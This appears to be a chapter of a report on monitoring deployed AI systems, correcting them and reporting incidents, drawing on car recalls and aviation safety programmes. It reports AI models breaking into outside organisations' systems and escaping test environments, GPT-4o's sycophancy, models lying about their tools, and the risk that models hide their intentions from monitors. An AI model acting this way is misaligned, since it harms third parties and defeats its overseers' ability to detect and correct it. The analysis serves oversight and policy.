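*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases emerged from a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. The review started with cybersecurity tests and looked first for incidents as serious as some that Anthropic had already disclosed, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems. It turned to less serious events later. Searching for the worst cases first is reasonable, but a minor incident can then go unnoticed for weeks in logs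 that the company already holds. The operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic on its own initiative.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that even a large search can miss an incident if it leaves out some of the relevant transcripts. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three serious incidents. The scan did not include a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August that set turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January.

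Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. First, software flagged the 9.2 million (1.9%) that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Second, Claude read the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring but weak evidence. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also similar because they all came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents. Planting a few dozen varied examples among the transcripts would have been a stronger test.

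Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether such actions happen once in a thousand runs or once in ten million. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such actions reliably.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of an incident until somebody responsible recognises it. It is worth separating from the time it takes to contain the problem and to tell the people affected, because different teams cause those delays. For the police tip, detection took 72 days and notification another nine.

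| Incident | Began | Latest possible detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (fixed) | At most 30 days |
| Second bug in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 (fixed) | At most 10 days |
| Fourth cybersecurity incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | Six to eight months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

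An average detection delay can mislead. It leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so a company with poor monitoring may report a short average. When the company starts to search old logs, it finds old incidents and the average rises. It is better to group incidents by the month in which they began and to update the earlier months as more are found. The company should also report the longest delays, since the typical delay may be two days even if the most serious incident took seven months to detect.

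Guidance from 2026 recommends that companies measure how long they take to detect and contain a problem, but has not settled how short that time should be. Pan and colleagues recommend tracking it along with missed serious actions, the burden of false alarms, and the share of unsafe actions that the system stops before they have any outside effect. Sidhu and colleagues favour continuous monitoring where investigators would otherwise lose evidence, and call the lack of standard monitoring requirements a significant gap. Rao and colleagues list how often it is best to monitor as an open question. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident are a separate matter.

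A company can set its own target for response time by deciding how many cases it will tolerate. If a fault harms ten people a day and the company will tolerate no more than 50 cases, it has five days to detect and contain the fault. In a service with a million conversations a day, the random sample of 10,000 a day described earlier would probably take about 30 days to catch such a fault. To catch it within five days, the company would have to sample at least six times as many conversations, or find a trigger that picks out those likely to involve the fault, and even then it would have no time left for triage.

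## Correcting the system and checking the correction

Once a team finds a fault, it can change the system, send out the change and watch the same data to see whether the failures stop. This loop gives a product cloud much of its commercial value. The maker saves on repairs, customers get a product that improves after they buy it, and the maker learns from each round of data what to change next. In 2022 Tesla completed the loop for its power steering in a few weeks. Its Autopilot recall of December 2023 went out just as quickly, but whether it worked is still disputed.

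### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, so this update had to change how people behave at the wheel. Tesla conceded in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that in some circumstances the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". But it said it disagreed with the regulator's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and planned to start sending them the software a week after deciding on the recall.

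NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five parts of the remedy:

- An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option on, a driver who overrides the steering by accident also switches off the cruise control, and the car slows enough to alert them.
- Stricter checks on the driver's attention when the car approaches traffic controls away from highways.
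- Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension for drivers after the system has cut them off three or five times, depending on whether it can use a cabin camera.
- Larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five cases in which the driver had probably switched off the steering by accident. The same three types of crash had occurred before the recall. NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The letter identifies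 this part as the single pull, which drivers could switch off even while driving.

Phil Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Nobody can judge that from the 20 crashes without knowing how far the cars drove, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes the single pull would prevent. Every company should write down such a prediction before it sends a correction, because otherwise it can call almost any result a success.

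Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes. These updates may have prevented crashes, but they make it harder to tell what the recall itself achieved.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, so the inquiry is probably still open more than two and a half years later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had the update by January 2026. That figure doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road.

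### Two other updates

An update can reach every vehicle without fixing the problem, as Waymo's robotaxis show. Some of them drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and Waymo finished updating every affected vehicle on 17 November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported during its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Neither side's figure accounts for how much the cars drove near schools, and citations depend on somebody recording the violation.

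A different power-steering fault, in 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars, had a clearer outcome. Excess voltage could damage parts on a circuit board, leaving the driver to steer without assistance. Tesla began sending a software fix in October 2023 and issued a recall in early 2025. NHTSA closed its analysis of about 376,000 cars in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), an article from the Chinese news service Jiemian, reports that complaints fell markedly after the update. Drivers notice heavy steering and complain about it, so a fall in complaints is reasonable evidence of a repair. It would be weaker evidence that a fix for driver inattention had worked, because drivers seldom report their own inattention. AI companies have both kinds of fault, and they should expect to spend much more on checking fixes for faults that users seldom report.

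### What an AI provider can change

A provider that hosts its own model can correct a fault without waiting for a download, unlike a carmaker updating two million cars. It has several ways to do this, which differ mainly in speed and in what else they affect. The times below are rough, except the rollback time, which comes from ChatGPT's rollback in 2025.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
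|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous model | About a day | Everyone on the hosted service | Old faults return and improvements disappear |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Only products whose prompt the company writes | The model may ignore the new line, or apply it where it doesn't belong |
| Add a filter | Hours for a fixed rule, weeks for a new classifier | All traffic that passes through it | It blocks some harmless requests, and some users learn to rephrase |
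| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Everyone who moves to the new version | Any behaviour may change |
| Withdraw a feature | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the feature | Legitimate users lose it and may turn to a tool that nobody monitors |

None of these reaches a model that people have already downloaded. A deployer that chooses to stay on a dated version of a hosted model also keeps the fault until it switches.

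The quick corrections are good stopgaps while engineers prepare a slower one. After either kind of correction, the company should track how often the failure occurs with each model and prompt version, much as Microsoft watched crash reports fall after its update against the Renos malware.

### Why retraining can cause new faults

A mechanic who replaces a worn brake disc doesn't have to check the headlights afterwards, because they are separate parts. A language model uses largely the same weights to answer questions about medicine, tax and poetry, so training on one kind of answer adjusts weights that the others use. Ordinary software falls somewhere in between. When Tesla's steering software release went wrong in 2022, engineers could restore the old calibration values, but no single value in a language model controls how much it flatters people.

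Failure rates from two successive OpenAI models, which Williams and colleagues measured in live ChatGPT traffic, moved in both directions:

| Failure, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Content about violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |

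In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Retraining may not explain all of these changes, because OpenAI also altered system prompts during the period, and failure rates often varied more while a single model was deployed than between models. But a company that had checked only for violent content would have seen GPT-5.4 as an improvement.

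### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, says the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, gives a more specific explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down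 ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The tests before release gave conflicting results:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
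- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

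OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give expert testers more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. These are sensible changes, but they are promises from OpenAI's own account, and neither page shows how OpenAI has since applied them.

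### Whether more usage data make a better product

The common argument for the improvement loop, that more usage data make a better product, held for Windows crash reports because every report recorded a real failure. It is less reliable for thumbs-up ratings, because a thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer, and people sometimes like bad answers.

More ratings would not have corrected this, because extra data reduce random error but not systematic error. Suppose users approve of 70% of frank answers and 73% of flattering ones. With 1,000 ratings of each, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so the preference for flattery is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.2 points and the preference is clear. A training process that rewards approval would then favour flattery more reliably than it would with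 the smaller sample.

More data therefore help only if the signal measures what the company wants to improve. The ratings still had some value because, according to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Keeping some signals out of training

OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and also used them as one of the measures in its A/B test. The test therefore partly checked whether training had raised the ratings, and gave little independent evidence that the ratings were a good target. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because a signal stops being an independent measure of quality once a company trains a model on it.

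The remedy is to keep some signals for monitoring only. These have to be of a different kind from the signals used in training. Examples are reviewers' scores on a random sample, code changes that developers later undo, and a survey a month after the conversation. Holding back some users' ratings would not be enough, because those users like flattery as much as everyone else. In its first account, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in how it uses feedback. If that means training on long-term satisfaction, the company will need another signal to check the result.

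A reserved signal also becomes less reliable when developers check many versions against it, even if they never train on it. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing a final check by luck. If a team tests 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team should record every use of the check and keep another set of cases for the version it intends to release.

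Reviewing 5,000 conversations a month at two minutes each takes about 167 hours. Reserving cases for testing can also delay the repair of a known fault, because those cases may be the best training examples the company has. Rotating them reduces the delay. After a few months as test cases, conversations can move to the training team, if their users consented to training, while new ones replace them. Some faults are serious enough that the company should train on the cases immediately and create a new test.

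A model's written reasoning is an especially useful signal to protect. Williams and colleagues detect misaligned behaviour partly by reading what the model writes before it answers, and they warn that future models may learn to obscure their intentions in that text. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent could plausibly teach it to hide its intentions.

### Tests built from past conversations

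In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a new model answers the last message in old ChatGPT conversations, so the team doesn't have to ask users what they like or rely on staff to think of the right questions. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

Across three releases, the team looked at the kinds of prohibited content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the team also compared the simulation with the simple assumption that nothing would change. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed a lot, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed about the same, so it did no better than that assumption overall. It is most useful for warning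 of large changes, which a company needs to know about before a release.

The team registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a second set on 20 April, after the release, using an improved simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the second set. But the people who approved the release could not have seen the second set when they made their decision.

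Models seldom recognise this kind of test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of standard evaluations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5 and that it can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. To find rare and catastrophic failures, a company still needs people who deliberately try to cause them.

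Replaying an agent's task is harder, because the files and websites it used have changed and an untested model should not touch live systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. A judging model then tried to tell the imitation from the original, and mistook the imitation for the original only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model could consult the original task, the code as it stood at the time and past tool results.

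Such a test could have helped with GPT-4o, but only if someone had told the grader to look for flattery or had found it in an open-ended audit. Because the method evaluates one response at a time, it would catch a single flattering answer more easily than the gradual effect of a month of agreement.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users and increases the share only when the results are good enough. A stopping rule, written before the release, sets the condition for halting or reversing it. Writing the rule first matters because staff with a launch date will find reasons to discount bad news. OpenAI had no agreed weight for the expert testers' doubts, and went ahead despite them because an A/B test was favourable.

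The small early stages of a rollout usually miss rare faults, as small random samples do. Detecting slow harms, such as emotional dependence, requires a comparison group of users who stay on the old model for weeks. The company has to run both models throughout, and having two versions in use makes complaints harder to interpret.

### One release decision

Suppose a medical chatbot handles a million conversations a day and sometimes miscalculates doses. Engineers retrain the model and replay 300,000 past conversations through the old and new versions. Reviewers also count cases of false reassurance, in which the chatbot tells someone with urgent symptoms not to worry.

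| Failure | Current model | Retrained model | Expected change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 30 | 6 | 80 fewer |
| False reassurance | 12 | 27 | 50 more |

The retrained model has fewer failures in total, but releasing it would make patients worse off if a case of false reassurance does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong dose (80 ÷ 50). The doctors advising the company put the ratio at about three. The increase of 15 cases of false reassurance has a standard error of about six, so it is probably real, and the company rejects this version.

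Engineers then add a line about urgent symptoms to the system prompt and repeat the replay. Wrong doses stay at 6 and false reassurance falls to 13, about the same as with the current model. The new line also sends about 50 more healthy people a day to a doctor, which the company accepts.

It plans to give the new version to 10% of users for three days, or about 300,000 conversations, with these rules:

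- Stop if the monitor finds 20 cases of false reassurance. At the current model's rate it would find about 12, and would reach 20 by chance only about 2% of the time. If the prompt fails in live use and the rate is as high as in the first replay, the rule has a 93% chance of stopping the release.
- Expand only if there are fewer than 15 wrong doses. If the fix works as well as in the replay, the release has about a 99.9% chance of passing.
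- Pause after any case that puts a patient in hospital, until somebody has investigated it.

Staff can check the false-reassurance total every hour without increasing the 2%, because a running total never falls. These figures hold only if the monitor catches every case. If it catches 70%, the company needs lower limits and a longer stage.

If the prompt fails and the company takes three days to notice and reverse the release, a full release would cause about 150 extra cases of false reassurance, compared with 15 at the 10% stage. But the staged release also does harm, because leaving 90% of users on the old model for those three days allows about 216 wrong doses that a full release would have prevented. The company can prevent most of these by switching off dose calculations for those users and referring them to a pharmacist. It then has time to complete the stage, and it keeps the old model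 loaded on its servers in case it has to reverse the release.

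## Reporting to people outside the company

In the medical chatbot example, the company chose which failures to count, counted them and decided whether the new model was safe enough to release. It may have done all of this well, but patients and regulators would have to take its word for it, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. Any product cloud has this limit as a means of oversight, since outsiders see only the field data that the maker chooses to release or is legally required to release.

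### Why companies keep the data and why outsiders want it

Companies have good reasons to keep the full records themselves. Their engineers know what each field in a log means and what else changed on the day of a failure. They can also act quickly, as Tesla did with its steering fault, while a regulator would have to wait for the paperwork. Sending a transcript to an outsider also creates another copy that somebody could steal.

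The case for outside access is that a company also chooses what to measure, and that choice can make it look better without anyone lying, as happened when Tesla compared its crashes with national figures. Outsiders can also compare reports across companies. If two providers' agents misuse the same payment tool, each provider sees a few odd cases, while someone who receives reports from both sees a pattern.

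A company can keep its full records private and still be required to report certain events. Voluntary access does not replace that duty. Anthropic's researcher pilot let outsiders study conversations on terms it set, and the EU Data Act lets owners obtain data from their own machines, but neither requires a company to report a failure to anyone.

### Crash reports for automated driving

NHTSA created such a duty in June 2021, when it ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The version now in force, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It separates driver assistance, which a person must supervise, from automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions.

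| Deadline | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, or a vehicle that needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | No report | Less serious crashes with property damage, for example above $1,000 |

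A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start the reporting deadline, even if the company has not established that the allegation is true or that the system caused the crash. The first reports are therefore fast and sometimes wrong, and companies correct them in later updates. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

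Companies originally had one day to report serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that they had to keep staff available at weekends to meet this deadline, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies tended to call the agency about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. A short deadline is useful only if the recipient is ready to read the report when it arrives.

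NHTSA released the first results in June 2022. Over about ten and a half months, carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including 273 with Teslas, 90 with Hondas and 10 with Subarus. Five people died and six were seriously injured. According to Michigan Public's *Nearly 400 car crashes in 11 months involved automated tech*, about 830,000 Teslas had these systems, and Honda said about six million of its cars did. That is 33 reported crashes per 100,000 Teslas and 1.5 per 100,000 Hondas.

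The ratio is very weak evidence about safety. The figures, like NHTSA's later totals, did not include mileage, and Tesla's telemetry picked up crashes that other makers could miss. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show. But questions abound*, added that the data could not include crashes the systems had prevented.

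The reports are much better at helping investigators find a defect, because how a crash happened then matters more than the crash rate. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving car company, after 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for stationary ones. Avride responded that its incidents were becoming rarer relative to mileage. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the order doesn't provide mileage, and a known fault should be fixed even if the rate is falling. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace the software.

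### Flight data that airlines pool

Airlines do collect data on exposure. Many airliners carry a recorder that stores hundreds of readings throughout each flight, and the airline downloads them afterwards. Software searches the readings for events such as an approach that was too fast or a warning that the aircraft was too close to the ground. In the United States this is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The recordings also cover uneventful flights, so analysts can calculate the number of events per thousand landings.

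Pilots would have good reason to resist a device that reports their mistakes, so the programmes protect them. Typically only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot chosen by the union, can identify a flight's crew. The gatekeeper may call the crew to ask what happened. The agreement between airline and union limits the use of the data for discipline. Since 2001, a federal regulation has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

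One airline may not have enough data to reveal a hazard. If it has three ground-proximity warnings on the approach to one airport, it can't easily tell whether its pilots or the approach route is at fault. If eight airlines have warnings on the same approach, the route is the more likely cause. Since 2007, a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing has pooled data from many US airlines. The non-profit MITRE runs the analysis. Airlines can compare themselves with the combined figures but can't look up a named competitor.

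AI providers could copy this by sending a neutral body their counts of each kind of failure, with the number of tasks in which it could have occurred. They would first need to agree on how to define those failures. They would also need a reason to take part, and they may have less reason than airlines do. A crash does serious harm to both pilots and airlines, and passengers who fear flying avoid every airline. An AI provider may suffer little when its model gives somebody bad advice, and may gain if customers hear about a competitor's failures.

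Pooling also hides the airlines' names, which leaves passengers and journalists little information with which to hold any one airline to account. It is designed for learning about hazards, while the crash order suits enforcement better because it names the company and backs the duty to report with fines. AI needs both kinds of reporting, because the near misses that engineers learn most from are the ones a company is least willing to publish under its own name.

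### AI reporting rules in December 2026

In July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | How fast | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
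| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Tied to high-risk rules that start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
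| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, with 5 for cybersecurity | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | In force since January 2026 |
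| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | A new state office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a machine. Article 72 requires their providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lives. This is the closest AI law comes to requiring a product cloud. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents.

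Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed the start date for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that listed systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them later.

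Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, while Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter. But chapter III contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so the reporting duty probably won't apply to any system until that test takes effect. A provider with a borderline system would be safer getting legal advice than relying on this reading.

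The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes two other changes that affect monitoring. The European Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers of listed systems three months to use them. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the company generally reports serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The AI Office may inspect such a company's premises and order it to retain data, so a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days may have to stop.

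The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the system. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A company that rolls back a faulty model should therefore keep the old version, its prompts and its settings.

Article 55 matters more now because it already applies. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, even when they aren't part of a high-risk product. The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and it sets deadlines in days for the reports that Article 55 requires "without undue delay".

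The US laws cover fewer events. Sidhu and colleagues set out SB 53's four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
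- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

Only the last can require a report before anyone is harmed. New York's law originally had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but legislators replaced it with California's definition. The governor announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the bill in December 2025.

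### One incident under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. It is less clear whether OpenAI was required to disclose it.

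Article 73 did not require a report, because a model taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system in the Act's sense.

Article 55 is the best candidate. If the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code would have given OpenAI five days to report it from when it knew its model was involved. Under the Act alone, a lawyer would have to argue that compromised servers amount to "serious harm to property", and DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, so a company whose unreleased model escapes could argue that it has nothing to report. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

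The EU has not settled whether its AI Act covers models that escape from tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised doubts about the Act's coverage. The Commission was questioning both companies in November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

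SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Two kinds of reportable incident depend on death or injury, so they do not apply if nobody was hurt. A third requires a catastrophe, and a break-in at one company is far below that scale. The last requires the model to deceive its developer, which escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve, and OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the escape materially increased catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act uses the same definition and was not yet in force.

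Of the four rules, one probably applied, and whether it did depends partly on whether the models were already on the market. NHTSA avoided this problem by including prototypes in its crash-reporting order, so a company that tests an unfinished car on a public road must report its crashes too. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a model damages or breaks into a system owned by someone outside the company, even if the developer hasn't released the model.

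The rules cover more ordinary harms less well. Neither US law would require a report about the ten users whom a chatbot told to double their medicine, even if one died, unless the developer had lost control of the model. In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model would have ten days to report a death or 15 to report serious harm to health, but only if it knew of the harm and thought its model was reasonably likely to be involved. No rule in the table would require a report about the near misses, the users who noticed the mistake in time.

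### Connecting use to harm

Incident reports have the same weakness as NHTSA's 392 crashes if nobody knows how much people used the systems. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *Position* that governments combine three kinds of information: where companies have integrated a model and how much it is used, how people use the applications built on it, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They argue that good estimates of AI's impact need evidence connecting use with consequences, and they suggest data points governments could collect.

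Suppose hospitals report 40 medication errors involving applications built on model A and 10 involving applications built on model B. Model A looks worse until the providers report that A handled 20 million medical conversations and B two million, which puts B's error rate at 5 per million and A's at 2. If the deployers add that nine of B's ten errors came from a single app for patients, that app becomes the first thing to investigate. Each group holds one of these three facts, so none of them could have reached this conclusion alone.

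No government has tried this on any scale, so its costs and risks are uncertain. Somebody would have to make sure the hospital's record and the provider's log refer to the same application and model version, and a database linking all these records would attract thieves. A government could start with totals by sector and model version, which need no personal data, and ask for linked records only when the totals suggest a problem.

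Linking also requires the parties to mean the same thing by "incident". Sidhu and colleagues compared the current definitions and found that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near misses, and California's definition includes some deception that has harmed nobody. The definitions from the EU and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, require harm. Counts made under different definitions therefore can't be added together.

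They regard differences in classification as less serious than differences in definition. Several classification schemes can coexist, because a database can sort the same event by cause for engineers and by harm for doctors, but a definition determines who has a legal duty. They propose a common reporting template and monitoring guidelines, both of which still need testing with real incidents.

### Open models and agents

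These arrangements all depend on some company being able to see the failure. The developer of a downloaded model usually can't, and may learn of an incident only from the news. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, its victims and the security firms they call would have the first evidence.

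In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) use this example to criticise New York's RAISE Act, which covers models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train. That made sense when only very expensive models were dangerous, but smaller models are becoming more capable, and an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can do. A modest model with access to a company's payment system can do more harm than a far more capable one that only writes text. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how autonomously a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use.

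They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. For an open model, that could include the site that distributes it, the cloud company that hosts it, the developer of the agent software and the business that uses it. Each sees something different. For example, the host may notice strange network traffic, and the business will know if money is missing. A report from either could identify the model and version, so the model's developer could warn other users even though it can't recall their copies.

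This is a sounder basis for reporting than training cost, but it is harder to administer. A regulator can estimate the computing power behind a few dozen large models, but it can't easily keep a list of every business that has given an agent access to its email. A workable rule would probably be triggered by the event, as the crash order is, and require a report from any business whose agent causes a listed harm. The state also needs a simple form for victims who have no duty to report. California's law already lets the public report incidents, but only the same four kinds of critical incident.

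Matias and Zhang also warn investigators that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Logs that the agent could not alter therefore matter even more when no provider has a copy of the conversation.

### Objections to reporting

**Privacy.** An incident report needs the model version, what the system did, what harm followed and how the company responded, but seldom the conversation itself. NHTSA publishes its crash reports without names, exact dates or the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Conversations are harder to anonymize than crash reports, because even a short account of an unusual illness can identify a patient. The public version could omit such accounts, and the regulator could ask for the trace when it investigates, under the same kind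 of access controls that a company should have for its own investigators.

**Trade secrets.** NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Outside researchers would most like to know these three things. NHTSA still receives them, so the exception limits public scrutiny more than official investigation. An AI rule should at least make version numbers public, because customers need them to tell whether an incident affects the model they use, and competitors would learn very little from them.

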